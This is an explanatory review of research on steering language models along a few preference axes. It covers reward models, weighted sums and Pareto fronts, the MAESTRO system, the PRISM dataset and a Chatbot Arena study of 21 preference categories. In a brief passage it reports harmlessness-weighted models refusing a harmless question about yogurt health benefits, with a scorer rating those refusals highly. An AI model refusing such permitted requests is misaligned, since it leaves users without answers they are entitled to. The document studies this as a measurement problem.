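# Whether a few preference axes capture what users want from language models

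## How language models are steered along a few preference axes

A preference axis is one scored quality of a language model's response, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, verbosity or humor. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to continue text from very large collections of writing. Their developers then use human feedback to bring the responses closer to what people like. The common method represents what people like with a single score. Steerable systems score several preference axes separately and let each user set weights, which determine how much each axis counts. Whether a few axes can cover what people want is an open question. It matters in practice because a company that offers its users five sliders has chosen in advance which differences between users it can accommodate.

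Consumer products already offer similar controls. In December 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, each with the options more, less and default, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes them as changing the model's style but not its capabilities.

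The argument for moving beyond a single score is that pooling hides disagreement. Gârbacea (2026) gives an example in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters like direct responses and 40% like careful caveats, a score trained on their pooled choices favors directness for everybody. Gârbacea wants models to learn each person's preferences, which goes well beyond adjusting a few axes, but the complaint about pooling motivates both approaches.

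### From pairwise choices to a score

The raw material is comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many thousands of such picks train a reward model, which is usually a language model fitted with an extra component that outputs one number for a response. The Bradley–Terry formula links those numbers to choices. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_A$ and $y_B$, it sets

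$$P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the picks that people actually made are as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big],$$

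with $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so a score has no natural zero. The formula also has no place for the identity of the person choosing. A crowd that splits evenly over two responses produces the same small score gap as one person who cannot decide.

A reward model's preferences depend on the comparisons used to train it. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with roughly 160,000 comparisons, has one part about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models, some on each part and some on both. On easy pairs from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the helpfulness models scored the better response higher 87% of the time. The harmlessness models did so only 18%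 of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and only 6% of the time on safety questions that should be answered rather than refused. Models trained on both parts did not consistently match those trained on one. Keeping separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness avoids that loss and lets a user choose the trade-off between them.

### Weights, the reference model and the preference front

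With $M$ reward models, every response has $M$ scores. Weights turn them back into one number:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r^{(m)}(x,y), \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_{m} w_m = 1.$$

A model trained only to maximize this number tends to drift toward odd text that exploits flaws in the scorers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same language model before this stage of training. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible policy, meaning the best rule for assigning probabilities to responses, then has an exact form:

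$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_w(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_w(x)},$$

where $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy starts from the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the weighted score. Take two responses whose weighted scores differ by one point. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other rise by a factor of about 2.7; with $\beta = 0.2$, by about 148. A response that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero whatever the weights, so steering redistributes probability within what the reference model can already produce.

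Changing the weights moves the policy along the preference front, the set of best achievable trade-offs between the axes (engineers and economists call it the Pareto front). Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give the usual definition: one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. The front consists of the options that nothing dominates. Suppose four versions of a model have these average scores:

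| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Weights 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | **7.8** |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

B dominates D, so D is not on the Pareto front and is not selected under any weights. The front consists of A, B and C, and each has the highest weighted sum under one of the three settings. On other fronts, some points may not be selected under any weights.

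The direct way to serve many users is to train one model for each set of preference weights, which quickly becomes expensive. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead trained one model per axis and averaged the models' parameters in the proportions a user asked for. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a single model on prompts that stated target scores, so a user's weights could be expressed as numbers in the prompt.

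### A 2026 system and its scorers

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) presents MAESTRO, a recent example of the technique built on LLaMA-2-7B, an older and fairly small open model. The prompt begins with the weights in plain English, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each axis. During training, the system draws a set of weights, generates a response, scores it on every axis, and updates the model toward a higher weighted score. A second procedure chooses which weights to train on, continually shifting toward those on which the current model performs worst.

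Without the training, the same prompts barely changed the model's responses. Even a MAESTRO model trained on a different pair of axes gave responses that spanned a range four to five times as wide as the untuned model's. Asked which animals a person could hunt for fun, the trained model listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and others when all the weight was on helpfulness. At equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about licenses and local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

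Behind each axis stands one frozen scorer:

| Axis | Scorer | Where its score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-2 reward model | Human choices in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF |
| Helpfulness | GPT-2 reward model | Human choices in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF |
| Humor | Classifier | Its raw output for the label "humorous" |
| Summary quality | GPT-2 reward model | Human choices between summaries of Reddit posts |
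| Faithfulness | Detector for summaries | Its raw output for the label "faithful" |

The humor score is unusual because it comes from a classifier that labels text as humorous or not, rather than from people choosing the funnier of two chatbot responses. According to Lee and colleagues, the score in practice favors brief, casual replies over long explanatory ones. In the prompt's description of humor, they likewise instruct the model to keep things brief and casual, with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. Someone who turns up "humor" hoping for jokes may mostly get shorter answers, because an axis reflects what its scorer measures, which may not match its label.

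Harmlessness has a similar problem. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, models trained on HH-RLHF refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt, and the harmlessness scorer gave those refusals high scores. A different harmlessness scorer that was not used in training scored the same refusals lower.

Some pairs of scorers also conflict more than others. Lee and colleagues took responses from a model trained for neither axis and counted how often two scorers ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scorers would agree 50% of the time. The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers agreed on 26% of pairs, humor and helpfulness on 36% to 38%, and summary quality and faithfulness on 44%. The strong conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness explains why that pair is the standard demonstration. Humor and helpfulness may conflict partly because of length, since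 the prompt describes helpfulness as thorough and detailed and humor as brief.

MAESTRO does well when measured by these scorers. One common measure is hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations that a front dominates. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly risky questions, MAESTRO reached a hypervolume of 10.6, compared with 8.8 for rewarded soups and 6.6 for Rewards-in-Context. Training MAESTRO took about 9 hours on one graphics processor, while training separate models for eleven weight settings took 102 hours.

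The choice of axes has hardly changed. Yang and colleagues used harmlessness, helpfulness and humor in 2024, with scorers from a public repository, and MAESTRO reuses their harmlessness and helpfulness scorers. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) plots a front over the same three axes, and *MATO* (2026) moves the weight between helpfulness and humor from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. Researchers seem more likely to have chosen these three axes for convenience than because of any study of what users ask for.

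### Three things "capture" can mean

A large hypervolume means that one model can reach many trade-offs between scores such as harmlessness and helpfulness. The measure doesn't involve users, so it can't show whether the axes capture what a user wants. That is a further claim, and people make at least three different versions of it.

One assumption is that the axes can *express* the user's ranking, meaning that some set of weights puts responses in the user's order. Rame and colleagues prove that if a user's true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the trained rewards, and if the averaged models cover the Pareto front, then some average is optimal for that user. The proof assumes that the user's reward has this form but gives no evidence that people's rewards do, which is the point in dispute.

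Another claim is that the axes predict the user's choices. Researchers fit weights to some of a person's choices and test them on others. They usually measure pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs for which the model correctly predicts which response the person preferred. Low-rank reward models are tested the same way, but their axes are also learned from choices. Even if the axes can express a user's preferences, prediction can fail because a few erratic choices may not be enough to estimate the weights reliably. Accuracy can also be high when the axes add no information about the individual, if most people prefer the same responses.

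The last is that the user *prefers the resulting model*. Showing this requires an experiment in which people talk to the steered or personalized model and to alternatives. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants ranked four models and then rated each on sliders for preference, engagement and apparent knowledge of their tastes.

A scorer that predicts a user's choices well does not necessarily produce a model the user likes. For example, a harmlessness scorer might predict a cautious user's choices very well because the response pairs that user saw included few absurd refusals. Training a model to score highly on it could then produce a model that refuses harmless requests. A user may also like a steered model because it is better overall, even if the preference weights contributed nothing.

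### Why the data must record who chose what

Suppose a hundred people each compare the same two responses once, anonymously, and the vote splits 50 to 50. Everyone may find the choice close and pick more or less at random, half may firmly prefer each response, or nobody may care but the form did not allow a tie. Personal weights could help only in the second case, and we can't tell from the vote count which case it is.

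Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a theorem. Code a choice as $+1$ or $-1$. Anonymous forced choices reveal the average answer and nothing more about the sources of disagreement. Stable disagreement is the variance, across people, of each person's own average answer, and putting the same question twice to the same person recovers it:

$$\tau = \operatorname{Cov}\big(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(2)}\big).$$

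$\tau$ is 0 in the coin-flipping crowd, where a person's two answers are unrelated, and 1 in the firmly divided crowd, where everyone gives the same answer twice. Hidden ties also give $\tau = 0$, so detecting them also requires an option to abstain. Saravanan and colleagues check the mathematics only on synthetic data, and the result assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on remembering the first, which real raters could easily violate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, without information about the annotators, no method that fits reward models by minimizing an average loss can consistently estimate how much rewards vary between users.

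Few preference datasets repeat a question to the same person, but some link many different choices to one person. If someone chooses the shorter response in nine comparisons out of ten, on nine different subjects, taste is a better explanation than chance. Context dependence, a change in how a person weighs the same qualities from one request to another, would undermine that inference.

### The PRISM dataset

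Much of the evidence on individual users comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which uses pseudonymous IDs to link every rating to the participant's profile. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the paid-research platform Prolific and collected the data between November 22 and December 22, 2023. The sample includes groups matched to the census in the United States and the United Kingdom, and smaller groups from 33 other countries.

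Participants first completed a survey in which they gave their background, described their values in their own words, and used sliders to show how important various attributes of a language model were to them. These slider ratings, made before participants saw any responses, are their stated priorities. Seven of the attributes appear again later in the study: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity and fit with the person's values.

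Each participant was then asked to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. The participant wrote an opening message, up to four of 21 models answered it, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The top-rated model continued the conversation, offering two responses per turn. At the end, the participant rated the top-rated first answer on the seven attributes, said how much each had mattered in choosing it, and could comment freely. The full dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses.

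The opening turn is the useful one for studying preference axes because different models answer the same message there, and four ratings yield up to six pairs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) keeps 29,347 opening responses from 1,396 participants for analysis. The highest and lowest ratings within a conversation typically differed by 52 points, so people did not find the responses interchangeable.

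Several features of the design limit what PRISM can reveal about any one person. Six conversations provide little data for estimating several weights. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from swaying the ratings, but this also makes a preference for long or short answers harder to detect. Participants chose their own subjects, so two people's ratings can differ because they asked different things. As a partial check, Kirk and colleagues looked at groups of near-identical opening messages, such as "Does God exist?", and found that people's preferences still differed. The survey's seven attributes also only partly match the axes used in the steerable systems. Both include helpfulness, and safety is close to harmlessness, but the survey leaves out humor and verbosity.

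## What a weighted sum of a few axes can and cannot express

A weighted sum of a few axes can rank responses in some orders but not others, and the number of possible orders can be calculated without studying any users. Cover (1967) did this calculation in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, using the example of an art judge who gives each painting several numerical marks and ranks the paintings by a weighted average. Ranking responses by their weighted scores on several axes is the same problem.

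### Counting the rankings

There are 120 ways to order five responses. With one axis, weights can produce two of them: highest score first or, if the weight is negative, lowest score first. Let $Q(m,d)$ be the number of orderings of $m$ responses that weights of either sign can produce on $d$ axes. Cover proved that

$$Q(m+1,d) = Q(m,d) + m\,Q(m,d-1), \qquad Q(2,d) = 2, \quad Q(m,1) = 2.$$

With two axes, a pair of weights can be drawn as an arrow from the origin of a plane, and only the arrow's direction affects the ranking. For any two responses, there is one line through the origin on which they tie. The first ranks higher on one side of the line, and the second ranks higher on the other. The ranking changes only when the arrow crosses such a line, so each sector between neighboring lines corresponds to one ranking.

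Two responses give one line and two sectors. A third response adds two lines, one for its ties with each of the first two. Each new line splits two opposite sectors, so the total rises to 2 + 4 = 6 sectors. A fourth response adds three lines and six sectors, for a total of 12 sectors, and a fifth adds four lines and eight sectors, for a total of 20.

With three axes, the tie lines become planes. The existing planes cut each new plane into $Q(m,2)$ pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. A weighted sum can therefore produce 24 + 4 × 12 = 72 rankings of five responses. With four axes, it can produce 24 + 4 × 24 = 120, which is all of them.

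| Responses | All orderings | 1 axis | 2 axes | 3 axes | 4 axes | 5 axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 18,990 | 128,288 |

The count assumes "general position", which Cover defines as no three points on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. That definition is slightly too weak to guarantee the count. Four responses at the corners of a square satisfy it, but the square's opposite sides are parallel, so some pairs tie at the same weights and only 8 orderings are possible instead of 12. Such coincidences can only lower the count, so the table still gives upper limits.

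A weighted sum of three axes can usually reproduce any ranking of the four opening responses in a PRISM conversation, even a random one, so a perfect fit to a single conversation isn't evidence that the axes are the right ones. With ten responses, a weighted sum of five axes can produce only 3.5% of the possible rankings.

### Weights that cannot go below zero

Steerable systems normally require weights of zero or more, which lowers the count further. Suppose five responses have these scores for helpfulness and humor: V (10, 0), W (9, 4), X (7, 7), Y (3, 9) and Z (0, 10). None dominates another. Put weight $t$ on helpfulness and $1-t$ on humor. V and W tie when $10t = 9t + 4(1-t)$, which gives $t = 0.8$. Each of the other nine pairs also ties at one setting. Ten ties divide the slider into eleven stretches:

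| Weight on helpfulness | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 to 0.80 | V W X Y Z |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | W V X Y Z |
| 0.70 to 0.60 | W X V Y Z |
| 0.60 to 0.56 | X W V Y Z |
| 0.56 to 0.50 | X W Y V Z |
| 0.50 to 0.45 | X W Y Z V |
| 0.45 to 0.40 | X Y W Z V |
| 0.40 to 0.33 | X Y Z W V |
| 0.33 to 0.30 | Y X Z W V |
| 0.30 to 0.25 | Y Z X W V |
| 0.25 to 0 | Z Y X W V |

Any five such responses allow at most 11 rankings. No setting of the weights matches a user who likes X best and V second. Negative weights would add the reverses of the nine rankings in the middle of the table, for a total of 20.

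The missing negative weights matter more when people disagree about which end of an axis is better than when they disagree only about how much the axis counts. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) tested for both kinds of disagreement in ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. It compared a model in which people differ only in how strongly they weigh shared dimensions with one that also lets them reverse a dimension. For faces, the simpler model was enough. For artworks, allowing reversal improved the predictions, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population on the abstract-to-figurative dimension, though that share was much smaller when a different group judged the same artworks. The joke dataset is the closest to a humor axis. Its 11,067 raters agreed with one another less than those in any other dataset, but allowing reversal barely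 helped. None of the datasets contains chatbot responses, so the results show that people can differ in these ways but not how often chatbot users do. Where users want opposite things, such as long and short answers, a developer can keep the weights positive by adding brevity as a second axis.

If someone wants a medium-length answer, no weight on length, positive or negative, will put that answer first. *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) studies rankings by distance from an ideal point, such as a voter's position on two political issues. On one axis, five responses can be ranked in up to 11 ways by distance, but only 2 by weights. On two axes, the maximums are 46 and 20. Cover's paper already contains a remedy, which is to add half the squared distance from the origin as an extra axis. Ranking by closeness to an ideal point then becomes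 an ordinary weighted sum, with negative weights allowed.

### A balanced response that no weights select

Suppose someone wants a wedding toast that is both funny and sincere. Toast A is all jokes and scores 1 on humor and 0 on sincerity, toast B is all sincerity and scores 0 and 1, and toast C has some of each and scores 0.4 on both. C is on the preference front, since A is less sincere and B is less funny. With weight $t$ on humor and $1-t$ on sincerity, A gets $t$, B gets $1-t$ and C gets 0.4. Either $t$ or $1-t$ is at least 0.5, so C never comes first. C comes last at equal weights, which a person who wants balance would naturally try.

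Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that choosing by a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line in from the high-scoring side and taking the first point it touches. The weights set the line's tilt. C sits in a hollow behind the line from A to B, so the sliding line always reaches A or B first. Lu and colleagues argue that fronts with hollows are a real problem when language models are trained with reinforcement learning, while *ParetoHqD* (2025) says only that such fronts may arise. In the toast example, whether a weighted sum can select the compromise depends on how good the compromise is. A toast scoring (0.6, 0.6) would come first at every setting between 0.4 and 0.6.

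Steered models sample their responses, so C would still appear sometimes. Suppose the reference model gives the three toasts equal probability and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.2. At equal weights, the formula for the best policy gives C a probability of 23%, and no other weights give it more. A smaller $\beta$ pushes the model harder toward the weighted score and makes C, the balanced toast, rarer. At $\beta = 0.05$, equal weights give it a probability of 6%.

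In this example, a provider could flip a coin and serve A half the time and B the other half. The average is then (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both axes. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, treat this as a general result. A system that may randomize needs only the policies that weights can select, because some mixture of them matches or beats any other policy's average on every axis.

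But the person will give only one toast, which will be all jokes or all sincerity, and no toast scoring (0.5, 0.5) exists. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that the reply treats as one. If $u$ is the value a person places on a set of scores $s$, the value of the average outcome is $u(\mathbb{E}[s])$, and the average value of the outcomes is $\mathbb{E}[u(s)]$. A company that processes thousands of videos a day can reasonably care about the value of the average outcome, while a patient who will undergo a treatment once cares about the average value of the outcomes.

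The value of the average outcome equals the average value of the outcomes whenever $u$ is a weighted sum, but otherwise the two can differ a great deal. Suppose the speaker judges a toast by its weaker quality, so $u(s) = \min(s_1, s_2)$. The coin flip's average outcome is worth 0.5, but each toast it delivers is worth 0, while C is worth 0.4 every time.

The reply works for some users and fails for others. If a person's liking really is a weighted sum, C was never their favorite and they lose nothing by using the sliders. Someone who asks for fifty slogans may also be happy with a mixed batch. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, make the same distinction for a daily journey, where a traveler may want cost and comfort to balance over many trips or on every single trip. Many chatbot requests are closer to the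 single trip, since the user reads one answer and uses it.

One remedy is to rank replies by their weakest score instead of a weighted sum. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sampled eight candidate replies per turn, ranked them this way, and trained a model to prefer the top one to the bottom one. In emotional-support conversations, the average weaker score was 0.64, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to imitate human supporters, so some of the gain may come from the extra training and not from the rule. The same language model picked the training examples and scored the results, so the scores don't establish that people in distress preferred the replies.

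The other remedy keeps the weighted sum and adds a third axis, whose score is the smaller of the first two. A becomes (1, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 1, 0) and C becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, A and B each get 0.3 and C wins with 0.4. Mertens and colleagues describe the general method of appending a nonlinear combination of existing features as a new feature. A developer could even give every response its own axis, and then weights could produce any ranking. So the claim that weighted sums can express people's preferences means little unless the axes are few and fixed in advance, and the same weights keep working on new prompts.

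### One set of weights for every prompt

The same weights have to work for a user's recipes, cover letters and arguments about religion. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) build this assumption into their formula by applying one set of non-negative weights to reward scores averaged over all prompts. They prove that a small portfolio of models can contain a nearly optimal one for every set of weights "(and hence, every user)". Like the proof for rewarded soups, this one assumes that a fixed set of weights describes each user. Kim and colleagues note that a person who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not like what weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce.

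Fitting many prompts at once is far harder than fitting one. With two axes and non-negative weights, only the relative weight of the axes affects the rankings. If each prompt has five responses, it has ten pairs of responses, and each pair can swap order at no more than one relative weight. Six prompts therefore allow at most 61 combinations of rankings, out of about 3 trillion ($120^6$). This limit holds even if the weights could match a good share of the rankings on each prompt alone.

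Pairwise choices, the usual data, are easier to fit, but the same thing happens. Each choice rules out all the weights that would have favored the other response. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, showed that with $d$ weights there is an even chance of fitting $2d$ random choices perfectly. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation of the underlying formula. Of the $2^p$ possible patterns of answers to $p$ comparisons, weights of either sign can fit

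$$C(p,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

A weighted sum of five axes can express every pattern of 5 choices, half the patterns of 10, about 1% of the patterns of 20, and roughly one in 6 million of the patterns of 40.

These fractions are more useful for judging a fit than for estimating how many users the axes fail, because people don't choose at random. Five weights that reproduce five of a person's choices show nothing, since they could have reproduced any five. If they reproduce forty, the axes have almost certainly picked up something real. Failure to fit all forty is harder to interpret. One careless click can make a perfect fit impossible even when the weights are right, and so can a preference that depends on context, such as wanting jokes in a toast but not in tax advice. Researchers therefore settle for pairwise accuracy, and the remaining errors need a closer look.

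### What the best weights leave unexplained

Suppose a researcher has found the best fixed weights for each person. The residual can still have four sources. Write person $u$'s rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$R_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot a(x,y) + g(x,y) + h_u(x,y) + \delta_u(x)\cdot a(x,y) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $a$ is the list of axis scores and $w_u$ is the person's fixed weights. The term $g$ covers omitted features that everyone values, such as accuracy when no axis measures it. The term $h_u$ covers omitted features that only some people value, such as a religious perspective. The shift $\delta_u(x)$ is the difference between the person's weights on this request and their usual ones. The term $\varepsilon$ is noise from slips, moods and arbitrary slider placement.

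The shares below are **invented** for illustration. In this example, the best fixed weights explain 50% of the variance in ratings of responses to the same prompt, and the four sources are uncorrelated and split the rest.

| Source of the residual | Invented share | New fixed weights on the old axes | New axes | More data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted features everyone values | 18% | No help | Recover it, with one weight for everyone | Helps to identify the features |
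| Omitted features only some value | 8% | No help | Recover it, with personal weights | Needed from each person |
| Request-specific shifts | 9% | No help, unless weights may vary by request | Recover some of it | Needed across many kinds of request |
| Noise | 15% | No help | No help | Repeated ratings measure it but can't predict the next slip |

With these numbers, adding the missing shared features would raise the explained variance from 50% to 68% without any personalization. Personal weights on further axes would add 8 points, and weights that change with the request would add another 9. No model could exceed 85%. A large residual is therefore weak evidence that users need more sliders, because much of it could be ordinary quality that a better single score would capture for everybody.

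More data also makes the estimates of a person's weights more accurate. The table leaves out the error in these estimates. In the same invented example, that error might lower the explained variance from 50% to 44%, and more choices from that person would recover those 6 percentage points without changing the axes.

Separating the four sources in real data requires two kinds of repetition. If many people rate the same responses and the model misjudges all their ratings in the same direction, they share the missing feature. Measuring the noise requires repeated questions to the same person, as in the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues. *Machine individuality* (2026) uses both kinds of repetition, though its raters are ten language models rating words, not people rating responses. Because each model gave many ratings, the analysis could separate the consensus about a word, a model's habit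 of rating everything high or low, its stable reaction to that word, and random variation. In PRISM, few responses have ratings from more than one person, so shared and personal features are hard to separate. Differences in how generously people rate matter less there, because a person's general tendency cancels out when responses in the same conversation are compared.

Even with ideal data, the distinction between an omitted feature and a preference that shifts with the request depends on which axes the model already has. For example, a user may dislike being lectured, while the model has axes for helpfulness and harmlessness but none for lecturing. Lectures appear mostly in answers about controversial subjects, and harmlessness scorers may reward them. The user will then seem to value harmlessness on most requests but dislike it on requests about abortion or immigration. Adding an axis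 for lecturing may remove this apparent shift, so that one fixed set of weights fits both kinds of request.

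## Twenty-one preference categories found in Chatbot Arena

If missing axes cause much of the residual, a developer needs to know how many axes a reasonably complete list would need. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou make the strongest published case that a short list is enough in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025). They report that 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences across individuals. A product with 21 sliders would be clumsy, but a model could estimate each user's 21 weights in the background.

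### From votes to categories

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a message, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) describes 33,000 conversations that the site gathered from more than 13,000 users between April and June 2023. Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the 18,319 English conversations that had a single question and a clear winner.

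Chatbot Arena users vote without giving reasons, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o guess them. For each comparison, they gave GPT-4o the question, both answers and the winner, and told it to list the most likely "stylistic" reasons for the choice, phrasing each as a preference for more of something. A vote for a short answer therefore became a preference for conciseness, and a vote for a long one might become a preference for thoroughness.

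This produced 4,469 distinct labels. GPT-4o then merged similar labels in batches of fewer than 250 until 230 groups remained, and Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the groups that appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. There were 21. These are the most common:

| Category | Share of comparisons | Distinct labels merged into it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% | 474 |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% | 414 |
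| Accuracy | 28.5% | 248 |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | 28 |
| Relevance | 15.1% | 202 |
| Engagement | 11.2% | 237 |
| Innovation | 5.2% | 96 |

The other 14 categories, which include practicality, organization and following instructions, each appear in less than 5% of comparisons. Most comparisons have two categories, so the shares add up to well over 100%. Clarity, thoroughness and accuracy make up about 60% of all category assignments.

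Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute this partly to the dataset. The models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker ones, and many of the questions were technical. When one answer is confused or wrong, most people will pick the other for much the same reason. The largest categories therefore seem to reflect answer quality more than differences in taste between users.

The list is also a poor match for the axes that steerable systems use. Helpfulness appears in 1.65% of comparisons and humor in 1.38%, while harmlessness is absent. This does not show that users care little about these qualities.

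GPT-4o used the helpfulness label narrowly, for things like offers of assistance. Asking it to give stylistic reasons may also have steered it away from safety and moral values.

The categories also differ by topic. In questions about computer science and AI, accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness dominate, and humor and engagement are nearly absent. In the arts and humanities, engagement, innovation and humor are more common than average. The meaning of a category can also change with the topic. For programming questions, conciseness often refers to compact code. These differences could mean that users' preferences depend on context, but they could also arise because two answers to a programming question rarely differ in humor.

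### Checks on the categories

Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States through Prolific and gave each of them 20 comparisons. The researchers told them that most people preferred Response 1 and asked them to tick every reason they thought applied, rather than choose between the answers themselves. One option was a detailed reason that GPT-4o wrote for that comparison. Four came from wider pools, such as reasons from the same category or topic, and the last was "other reason(s)".

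The raters ticked the reason GPT-4o gave more than 70% of the time, and ticked reasons from the matching category more often than random ones. They chose "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover over 90% of real human preferences.

That conclusion is too strong, because a low rate of "other" shows only that the raters usually found something plausible among five specific phrases, one of which GPT-4o had written for that case. Some of the alternatives were also easy to reject. For a request for three concise statements about cars and computers, one option was that the response explained a sonnet's theme well. The raters were also explaining a stranger's vote, so their agreement makes GPT-4o's reasons plausible but doesn't show that the original voters had them.

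Evidence from people's own accounts is mixed on whether language models can infer their reasons. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, had 1,058 people privately note why they sent each message to a chatbot and how they reacted to each reply. Leading language models had difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversations. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaFactor*, tested their own method for inferring reasons on the same dataset and report that it recovered most of them. Neither result directly tests GPT-4o's guesses about Arena votes, because the ThoughtTrace notes do not explain choices between two answers.

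Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2 7B and Ministral 8B, separately on the comparisons in each category. Training on the conciseness comparisons shortened responses by about 60%. Of the 42 combinations of model and category, 14 improved significantly according to a language-model judge and 3 got worse. One of the failures was Ministral trained on clarity, the most common category. Some of the categories can evidently be used as axes for steering models, but the experiment provides little evidence about how many axes users need.

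### What the 89% counts

The paper variously describes the 89% as variation across individuals, a share of the dataset, and a share of the 4,469 distinct labels. The last description doesn't match the paper's tables, in which the 21 categories contain 2,752 labels, or 62%. The 89% is probably the share of comparisons that received at least one of the 21 categories. If so, it measures coverage, which can be high even when the categories explain nothing about users' choices.

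Clarity alone covers 48% of the comparisons. A category called "better answer" would cover all of them but would not help predict which answer a person will prefer.

A further problem is that GPT-4o saw which answer won before it gave a reason. Suppose coin flips had decided the votes. Given one long and one short answer, GPT-4o could write "thoroughness" if the long one won and "conciseness" if the short one did. Both are on the list, so coverage would probably remain high even though the votes contained no information about users. Pairwise accuracy would fall to 50%, because a model has to predict the winner without seeing the vote.

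In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran that harder kind of test on similar lists. Language models proposed written principles that might explain a set of votes, and the researchers selected up to 30 of them and applied them to new pairs of responses. On average across Chatbot Arena, PRISM and AlpacaEval, a language model given the list picked the preferred response 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for a simple majority vote among the principles.

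The two procedures used the same principles but agreed on only 73% of pairs. A list that contains both clarity and conciseness doesn't determine which answer to prefer when one is clearer and the other is shorter, and the 21 categories have no weights to settle such conflicts. Clifford and colleagues also rewrote weak principles so that they applied to more pairs and were more often right, but prediction accuracy rose by only about one point, to 65.5%.

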